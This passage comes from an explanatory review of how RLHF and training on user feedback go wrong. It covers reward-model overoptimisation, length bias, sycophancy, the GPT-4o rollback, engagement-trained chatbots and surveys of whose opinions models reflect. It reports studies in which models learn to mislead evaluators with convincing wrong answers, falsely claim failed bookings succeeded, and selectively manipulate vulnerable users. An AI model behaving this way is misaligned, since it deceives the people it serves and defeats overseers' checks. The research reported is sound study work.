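| 225 | 15.0 | 0.44 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0.00 |

The gain peaks where the slope, α − β log d − β, equals zero. This happens at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is 7.4 in the example, and the gain there is βd, or 0.74. By a KL divergence of 403, the model is no better than when it started. In the experiments, larger proxies had a lower β but almost the same α. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.08 in the example moves the peak to a KL divergence of 245 and raises the peak gain to 1.25, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow training to go much further before it stops helping.

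Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making several passes over the same comparisons made no difference. A 6 billion parameter language model started out better than the 1.2 billion parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed, replies that score 2 points above average are 1 point better on average. The gold score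 would then rise half as much as the proxy score, but it would keep rising.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits these results well.

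A gold model is an imperfect substitute for people. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) uses the same design, and its gold model had a validation accuracy of 75.2 percent on preference data. The design also leaves out the labellers' own mistakes. An experiment with real comparisons shows the same divergence. In 2022, as Lambert recounts in *Over Optimization*, Anthropic researchers split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against one of the two reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that reward model's score stopped carrying over to the other's.

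### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer replies. They grouped replies by length into 20-token bands and compared the average reward within each band before and after proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. All the models were based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and language models simulated the human judges.

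WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers, the Stack Exchange data use upvotes, and RLCD uses automatically generated preferences between conversational replies.

| Dataset | Average tokens, SFT to PPO | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, learned reward | Win rate over SFT, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
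| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from preferences. The simulated judges may favour longer replies, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight SFT replies won only 48 percent of comparisons on WebGPT and 52 percent on RLCD, even though those replies were longer than the ones from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

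The preference data favoured length only mildly, with the longer reply winning 56 to 63 percent of the time. The reward models favoured it more strongly, with a correlation between length and score of 0.55 to 0.72 among replies to the same prompt. Most comparisons were hard to learn from, and the easy ones tended to be those where the longer reply won.

The effect was smaller when people did the judging. Length explained about a third of the gap between Stiennon and colleagues' feedback-trained and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters. Their 6.7 billion parameter reward model was still biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the new version 76 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66 percent of the time. For improvements that made the summary longer, both figures were about 89 percent.

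### Agreement with the user

A model is sycophantic if it seeks people's approval in ways they don't want, for instance by agreeing with a user who is wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of this fault. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent. Llama 2 was affected most and GPT-4 least.

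To test whether human preferences encourage sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic preference dataset on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. They then used logistic regression to predict people's choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though each feature changed the probability of a reply being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful replies.

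Optimisation can turn a small preference into a large one. Suppose agreement raises a reply's chance of winning a comparison from 50 to 56 percent, all else being equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward difference of 0.24. At the RLHF optimum with a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of agreeing rather than disagreeing would grow about elevenfold. But real replies differ in many ways at once. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The same reward model picked more truthful replies when its prompt included a user's explicit request for the truth, so it could evidently distinguish truthful replies from untruthful ones to some extent.

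Sycophancy may start before preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families, covering pretraining, SFT, preference optimisation and the final release. Pretrained models seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint with further training sometimes did. If the user named an alternative, most of these further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

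SFT alone therefore seems enough to produce this behaviour. Models may not have learned it from human demonstrators, though, since SFT data often come from models that have already had feedback training. Yao and colleagues also note that earlier studies found sycophancy in pretrained models, and they distinguish giving in to objections from a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin.

### Convincing answers that are wrong

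A person who can't check an answer has to judge it by how convincing it sounds. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct program. RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passage questions and 18.3 for the programs.

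Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a perfect reward, which a model earned only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the passages, the models had no incentive to explain their answers well, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The misleading answers therefore came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself, but the perfect reward didn't teach the models to help users see that an answer was right.

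### Defences and how well they work

The KL penalty is the standard defence against overoptimisation, but it doesn't correct the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The language model stayed closer to its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance was no higher. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and Lambert claims that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given distance.

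In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, tripling the penalty cut WebGPT replies from 230 to 120 tokens. But simulated judges preferred the ordinary PPO model's replies 55 percent of the time, and 85 percent of the remaining reward gain came from length. Removing the penalty was also harmful, lowering the win rate over SFT from 64 to 51 percent with a length-only reward on RLCD.

Correcting the preference data can do better, but not reliably. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter replies won equally often. On Stack Exchange, the resulting model wrote shorter replies than the SFT model, and simulated judges preferred its replies to those from ordinary PPO 57 percent of the time. On RLCD, the figure was 44 percent. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely more accurate than chance.

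Fresh comparisons address the main cause of the decline, because people judge the kinds of reply the model has started to write. If developers divide training into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. In the worked example, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 7.4 from 0.74 to 1.76. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add across rounds, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward model partly on more than 8,000 fresh comparisons between summaries by models trained against the previous reward model, but they didn't measure how much these helped.

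Another defence is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, so that a reply does well only if all of them rate it highly. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that this nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and reduced it in reinforcement learning. But reward models trained on the same comparisons can make the same errors, and *PIRA* (2025) describes the protection as partial.

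Checkable rewards work where an automatic test covers everything that matters, which is rare outside mathematics and code. For other tasks, developers now often use rubrics, lists of criteria that a grading model checks one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows that models overoptimise rubrics too. In a medical experiment, the gold score on unfamiliar questions peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the rubric score kept rising to 72 percent. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

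### The faults that imitation copies

Imitation has a milder version of the same problem. A model that imitates perfectly shows a fault only as often as its demonstrators did, but reinforcement learning can make a rare fault universal if the reward model scores it highly.

Stiennon and colleagues found a clear case of faulty demonstrations in CNN/Daily Mail, a standard collection of news articles with reference summaries. Labellers gave the references an average of 5.54 out of 7, while an article's first three sentences scored 6.23, or an estimated 5.68 after correcting for length. The researchers looked closely at 20 comparisons in which the reference lost badly, and found that 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 added information that wasn't in the article. This is probably because the references came from the highlights on news sites, which editors often write for people who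 have already read the headline.

One article was about a Dutch company that hired pole-dancing robots to attract visitors to an event in London. The reference summary described the robots and the artist who made them but did not mention the company. A model fine-tuned on such references also left out the company, and it gave the artist's surname without identifying him. A model of the same size, trained with feedback on Reddit posts and never on news summaries, reported that the company had hired the robots for its event.

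## Evidence from deployed systems that learn from their users

InstructGPT's contractors had to guess what users wanted. Once a chatbot is deployed, its developers can observe users directly, recording what they ask for, how they react to the replies and whether they come back. In this closed-loop feedback, developers train the next model on some of these records and release it to the same users, whose reactions then help train the version after that.

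Users react to replies in several ways. A thumbs-up applies to one particular reply, but few people give one, and a missing rating doesn't show whether the reply was good. A follow-up such as "shorter, please" explains what was wrong, but someone first has to work out which messages are complaints. Continued use can be measured for everyone, including people who never rate anything, but a person may keep typing because the replies are good or because none of them has answered the question.

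Developers compare two models with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign each user to one of the models. The two groups are then alike apart from the model, so a difference in behaviour too large to be chance must come from the model. But the test measures only the behaviour that developers chose to count, and only while the test runs.

### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn more heart reactions, which users give to about 0.1 percent of replies. The researchers chose hearts partly because they were associated with later use. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a product may both give more hearts and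 return.

The reward model learned to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart from a million replies, a tenth of which had one. It had no comparisons between replies, so a reply that the user liked but didn't give a heart counted as a failure. Even so, its average scores for ten earlier models correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta saw in A/B tests.

Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots with rewards for helpfulness and safety, varying only the weight given to hearts. Each chatbot answered at least a million prompts in the A/B test.

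| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,100 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest weight raised hearts by 28 percent, or about one extra heart per 3,600 replies. The smaller weight raised them by 9.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to almost 19 percent. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

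The replies became more cheerful but not longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Users often give a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The most heavily trained chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. In one example, the reward model gave a high score to a reply that answered a user's greeting with "It was nice chatting with you."

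Both heart-trained chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's character chatbots, describes a likely cause. Users often give the thumbs-up to the answer that follows a clarifying question rather than to the question itself, so a model that predicts thumbs-up ratings comes to favour long answers over questions. In the refund example, demonstrations fail to teach the model to ask for missing information, and ratings of single replies may teach it not to ask.

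### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

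GPT-4o's training already combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that these changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

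A modest increase in the weight given to the ratings could make training favor flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the existing rewards score a flattering reply 0.2 below a frank one, while the ratings score it 0.5 above. If the ratings are added with a weight of 0.3, the flattering reply's total reward is 0.05 lower, and training with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.6. If the ratings' weight is 0.5 instead, the flattering reply's total is 0.05 higher, and training multiplies those odds by 1.6.

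OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained on ratings should do well on ratings, whether or not its replies serve people better. Han and colleagues' test has the same weakness, because it counted hearts, which their model was trained to get.

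Some of the expert testers who try each new model by hand thought this one "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no tester explicitly flagged it, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well to it, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

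A user may enjoy one flattering reply but tire of a hundred. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to let users adjust the chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI didn't give up training on users' ratings, but in its second post it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, rely more on hands-on testing, try some models with volunteers first, and block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

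### Users who reward bad advice

Aggregate results can also hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which also rated its replies. The researchers then trained it with KTO, a method that learns from single replies marked good or bad, before the next round.

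In the first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that favoured bad behaviour, and the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged users who said they were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. In another setting, the model's booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to discourage the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

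Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-like conversations so that most users did not give high ratings to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2 percent did, the model learned to recognise those users and give them harmful encouragement, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

Two percent of users can be enough to make a model manipulative because the optimum in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is separate for each prompt. If the model can tell from a prompt that the user rewards bad advice, good ratings from the other 98 percent don't discourage it from giving that user bad advice. Someone who read 100 conversations at random would find about two bad ones. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

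The remedies were unreliable. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using a language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led the trained model to manipulate users more subtly.

It is not known how often this would happen with real people. The researchers had the susceptible users' backgrounds written to imply that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and real users may show these traits less clearly. The researchers acknowledge that their simulated ratings don't represent users in general, but think a minority of users could plausibly give such ratings.

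### Learning from corrections

A model can learn more from a user's correction than from a heart reaction. If someone asks for five career ideas and then adds "I can't afford to stop working", the second message indicates what was wrong with the first list.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27 percent of the messages were opening requests, another 27 percent retried the same request with some feedback, and 1 percent were praise. From the sixth turn on, 83 percent were such retries with feedback.

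The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two ways. In one, the model rewrote an unsatisfactory reply using the user's next message, and the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train it to prefer the rewrite. In the other, the model wrote 64 replies to each request, and a reward model picked the best and worst using a summary of that user's past conversations. The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 model, judging as the user might, preferred the trained models' replies to ChatGPT's original ones.

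| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's reply |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's next message | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's next message | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the user's history | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the user's history | 51.3% |

Most of the gain, 14 of the 19.5 points, came from rewriting replies without the user's next message, and using that message added about 6. Ten human judges also preferred the two user-trained models to the original, 73 and 74 percent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred replies alone did worse than training that also used the rejected ones, in line with Tajwar and colleagues' experiments.

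The signal was also very noisy. When Jin and colleagues did not filter the rewrites with reward models, the gain fell from over 20 points to 2.5. They introduced some of the noise themselves by replacing ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama, which meant that a user's complaint could be about a fault the new reply didn't have.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) gained less from similar data. They labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in about nine out of ten follow-up messages, about twice the share implied by Jin and colleagues' figures. The sample was small, and they counted rephrased requests as feedback, whereas Jin and colleagues counted heavily reworded ones as new requests. Feedback is also hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36 percent of the messages they had marked as feedback in these conversations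 and others from the site Chatbot Arena.

Users' praise was a poor guide to quality. In the Chatbot Arena data, the prompts that led to praise were worse on average than prompts picked at random. Many came from people who were trying to jailbreak a model, or get it to break its safety rules, and praised it when it did.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models on WildChat data. For the versions trained with supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies based on either the user's original request alone or the request and the user's complaint. GPT-4 graded the models' replies on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench.

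| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna 7B | MT-Bench, Mistral 7B | WildBench, Vicuna 7B | WildBench, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on replies that drew praise or complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| SFT, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| SFT, requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| SFT, same requests, replies that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

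Using users' complaints gave the best results on the short questions, but on the harder WildBench requests it did worse than ignoring what users had said and imitating a stronger model's replies to random requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are clear and complete, and that training a model to guess at unspoken wishes makes it follow such requests less closely.

This is the problem of hidden knowledge again. The writer of the new list of career ideas saw the remark about money and so left out full-time courses. The model being trained is given only the original request, so it learns to leave out full-time courses for everyone who sends that request. Jin and colleagues' summaries of past conversations may help by giving the model some information about the particular user.

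### Characters on Instagram and WhatsApp

The fullest public account of the whole loop is by Nie and colleagues (March 2026). It covers 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of these versions to the public between the launch in July 2024 and April 2025.

For each version, Meta gathered recent conversations, filtered them for safety and privacy, and had trained annotators compare replies for how engaging they were. Meta trained a reward model on these comparisons. The current models then generated several replies to real conversations, and Meta used the reward model to select the best ones for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the imitation stage. After that came a little DPO and a longer stage of reinforcement learning. Meta rebuilt much of the SFT data for each version, so the imitation stage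 was also part of the feedback loop.

Nie and colleagues tried predicting users' own reactions: hearts, thumbs, written comments and whether a user would send another message within 10 minutes. They judged these predictions too exploitable to use in reinforcement learning, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. They used only two of them, the predictions of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing, and only to help choose replies for SFT.

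Meta's A/B tests lasted seven days and measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much the active ones used them (depth). Seven of the eight public versions improved on the model they replaced, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. The exception, version 12, left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05 percent) and reduced depth by 2.9 percent. Its replies had won 70.7 percent of comparisons scored by the reward model trained on user traffic, above the usual 50 to 65 percent, but only 43.7 percent of those scored by the one trained on internal conversations. This was overoptimisation, which the A/B test could detect because it measured use of the characters rather than the reward. Meta has since treated a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

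The account also provides evidence that reward models trained on fixed data become less accurate over time. A reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5 percent of September's comparisons but only 57.2 percent of October's, where guessing would get 50 percent. Adding October's data to the training set raised agreement on October's comparisons to 72.1 percent. Users may have been asking for different things, but the replies also came from newer models, so the drop can't be attributed to users alone.

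In another test, Meta trained two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, one on conversations with its latest model and one on conversations with earlier versions. Training on the newer conversations gave 10.6 percent more depth and 1.6 percent more breadth. Both copies wrote new replies during training, so the gain came from the conversations leading up to those replies.

Those conversations can also pass on a model's habits. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the text given to the reward model so that it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns.

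Most product updates change several things at once, unlike comparisons such as the one between fresh and old conversations or the one between Han and colleagues' three chatbots. Version 9 introduced image generation, and version 10 let the model offer pictures unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for that version's gain. They also say that model updates don't account for all the growth in use over the period. Even when an update does increase use, people who spend longer talking to an invented character may or may not be better off.

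Outsiders can't check most of this evidence because the companies hold the data and decide what to publish. Han and colleagues, for example, removed the numbers from their chart of predicted and actual hearts. The published A/B tests also don't show how a model trained only on demonstrations would have done with the same users, because Meta's and OpenAI's baseline models had already been trained on feedback.

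## Surveys of whose preferences the models match

About 40 contractors judged InstructGPT, mostly on other people's requests, whereas users judge a deployed chatbot themselves. Whether a model fits "human preferences" depends on how closely its raters resemble its users.

### What InstructGPT's contractors had in common

Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary demographic survey from Ouyang and colleagues. About three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 percent, and Americans 17 percent. OpenAI had picked its contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers about which replies were better. The researchers also wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat. The customers were also unrepresentative of the public, since for most of the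 project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees.

The contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. A second group, from the same hiring companies, took no screening test and labelled no training data. Its members agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split the training labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by the labellers they had trained on and 69.6 percent of those made by the left-out group.

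The small drop suggests that the reward models had learned tastes these contractors shared, not just individual quirks. It gives little evidence about the tastes of people of other ages and backgrounds who never read OpenAI's instructions.

An agreement rate of 73 percent also does not show why people disagree. Suppose that in every comparison 84 percent of labellers would choose one reply and 16 percent the other. Two labellers picked at random then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73 percent. The rate is the same whether every labeller makes a mistake 16 percent of the time or a fixed 16 percent of them always want something different. OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so it could not easily tell where contractors disagreed.

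The subject matter also raised agreement between labellers, since only 11 percent of the test prompts asked for opinionated content and under 1 percent asked for a moral judgment. If people split 60 to 40 on a tenth of comparisons, two random labellers would agree on just 52 percent of those, but the overall agreement rate would fall only from 73 to 71 percent.

### One reward for a divided population

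Suppose that 60 percent of the people who ask for career ideas want a brief list and 40 percent want long explanations, and that everyone picks the length they want. Brief replies then win 60 percent of the pooled comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives brief replies a reward 0.41 higher than long ones.

The table assumes that people write at the length they like to read, so a model trained to imitate them writes briefly 60 percent of the time. RLHF starts from that model.

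| Training | Brief replies | Satisfied, of those who want brief | Satisfied, of those who want long | Satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of representative text | 60% | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| RLHF, β = 1 | 69% | 69% | 31% | 54% |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 99% | 99% | 1% | 60% |
| A model that knows what each user wants | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If 60% of users want short replies and 40% want long ones, a model that maximises average approval writes short replies for everyone. This satisfies more people than imitation does, but almost nobody in the minority. A model trained by imitation keeps the 60/40 split but assigns lengths at random, so nearly half of users get the wrong one. A model that gives each user the length they prefer produces the same split, so matching the population is a poor measure of whether individuals get what they want.

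RLHF can match the 60/40 split by coincidence, for instance if the reference model gives short replies half the time and β is 1. It would still not identify which users want which length.

### Comparisons with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, looked for such effects in political and social opinions. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls of Americans. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of people who chose it, both in the whole sample and in each of 60 demographic groups. Their score is 1 for a perfect match and falls the further answers would have to move along the scale of options to match, so "a fair amount" counts as closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" does.

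The table compares davinci, a pretrained GPT-3 model, with text-davinci-003, the RLHF-trained model that LIMA's raters also saw.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The pretrained model matched poorer people better than richer ones, while the RLHF model matched richer people better and also leaned towards liberals. But the RLHF model matched every group in the table less well than the pretrained model did, including richer people and liberals.

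The main reason is that text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option. Its answers were close to the most common view among liberals and moderates. For example, its answers showed over 99 percent approval of Joe Biden, but real liberals disagree with each other far more than that. This resembles the brief-for-everyone outcome, though feedback training can also reduce variety for other reasons.

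OpenAI's later models best matched the opinions of groups that resemble InstructGPT's contractors, who were mostly young and well educated. Santurkar and colleagues don't claim that the contractors caused the shift, because OpenAI hasn't published who labelled the data for its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the pretrained ones, so the shift doesn't always follow feedback training.

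Some of these results may come from the multiple-choice format. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that the models tended to pick whichever option was labeled A. When they averaged over different orders of the options, the pretrained models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question.

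A model that answers yes and no equally often will seem to represent a group split 55 to 45 much better than a group split 90 to 10, even if the model has learned nothing about either group. In the Pew polls, the groups that pretrained models matched best, such as moderates and people on low incomes, gave answers closest to an even spread. People over 65 and the widowed, whom the models matched worst, gave answers furthest from it.

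This is a serious objection to ranking groups by how well a pretrained model represents them. Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they reordered the options, but reordering doesn't remove a model's tendency to spread its answers evenly across them. The two teams disagree about the liberal shift after RLHF, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect is also an artefact of option order.

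In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had models answer in their own words, as if to a pollster, instead of choosing option letters. A language model then sorted the answers into the survey's categories. They compared pretrained and post-trained versions of three models on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. They also separately asked each model to estimate directly what share of people had chosen each option. The table gives the average error, the share of answers that would have to change to match the survey.

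| Model | Interviews, pretrained | Interviews, post-trained | Estimates, pretrained | Estimates, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

Post-training made the models' interview answers much less like the public's, but it improved the estimates from two of the three models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the best estimates, with an error of 14.2 percent. A post-trained model may therefore estimate fairly well how the public divides without reproducing that division in its own answers. Post-training included both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and feedback, so the comparison can't show which of them narrowed the answers.

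An even split across all four options has an error of 27.1 percent, which makes the pretrained models' results less impressive than they look. But these models were clearly better than an even split on a measure that treats near misses as smaller errors. They also reflected which groups differ most, which an even split cannot do. They shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them.

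### Asking people about replies

A poll can show whose opinions a model's answers resemble, but people don't necessarily want a chatbot that shares their opinions. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) instead records what people thought of the replies. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models on subjects they chose. They rated each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines on what makes a reply good. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can check whether a result depends on who took part.

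Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various model qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with little disagreement. Participants disagreed more about whether a model should reflect their own values. Those ratings averaged 54 and were spread widely on both sides.

PRISM covers only English speakers, and its participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep replies to 50 words so that length wouldn't sway the ratings, so the data are unsuitable for estimating how many people want long replies.

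*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey ten times as large, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 15,000 participants chose between four replies to everyday requests. Three were selected by hand, with two expressing opposite values and one balanced between them. The fourth was Llama 3.3's default reply. The main results concern two contrasts from research on world values, between secular and traditional outlooks and between self-expression and security.

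People in every country varied widely on both contrasts. In English, the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested almost always wrote secular, self-expressive replies, which matched the scores of only 41 percent of participants. Some of the spread among people is probably due to chance, because each person's scores are based on about 14 choices. The main analysis also excludes every case where a participant chose the default Llama reply.

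This uniformity limits what models can learn from feedback. Some users who write "I'm struggling with a loss" want comfort that draws on their faith, and others want secular advice. Developers who show people four secular replies cannot learn who wanted a religious one. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, a set of four ordinary samples contained no traditional reply, or none that emphasised security.

Zhang and colleagues fixed much of this by asking one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent. They then trained Llama models to favour a chosen value, using GPT-4o as the judge in place of people. With ordinary samples, SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning barely shifted the models. With the varied samples, the trained models won about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons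 with the originals. Because the same judge labelled the data and scored the results, this shows that the value became learnable but doesn't show whether users liked the new replies.

Different groups of people share some preferences. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) compares replies before and after changes meant to reduce risks such as unfairness. Participants generally preferred the safer versions, and the study found no statistically significant effect of location, language or experience on that preference. Detecting smaller differences between groups takes large samples, such as the one in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). That study compares 28 models using 23,404 British and American participants, sampled by age, ethnicity and politics.

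### Serving people who disagree

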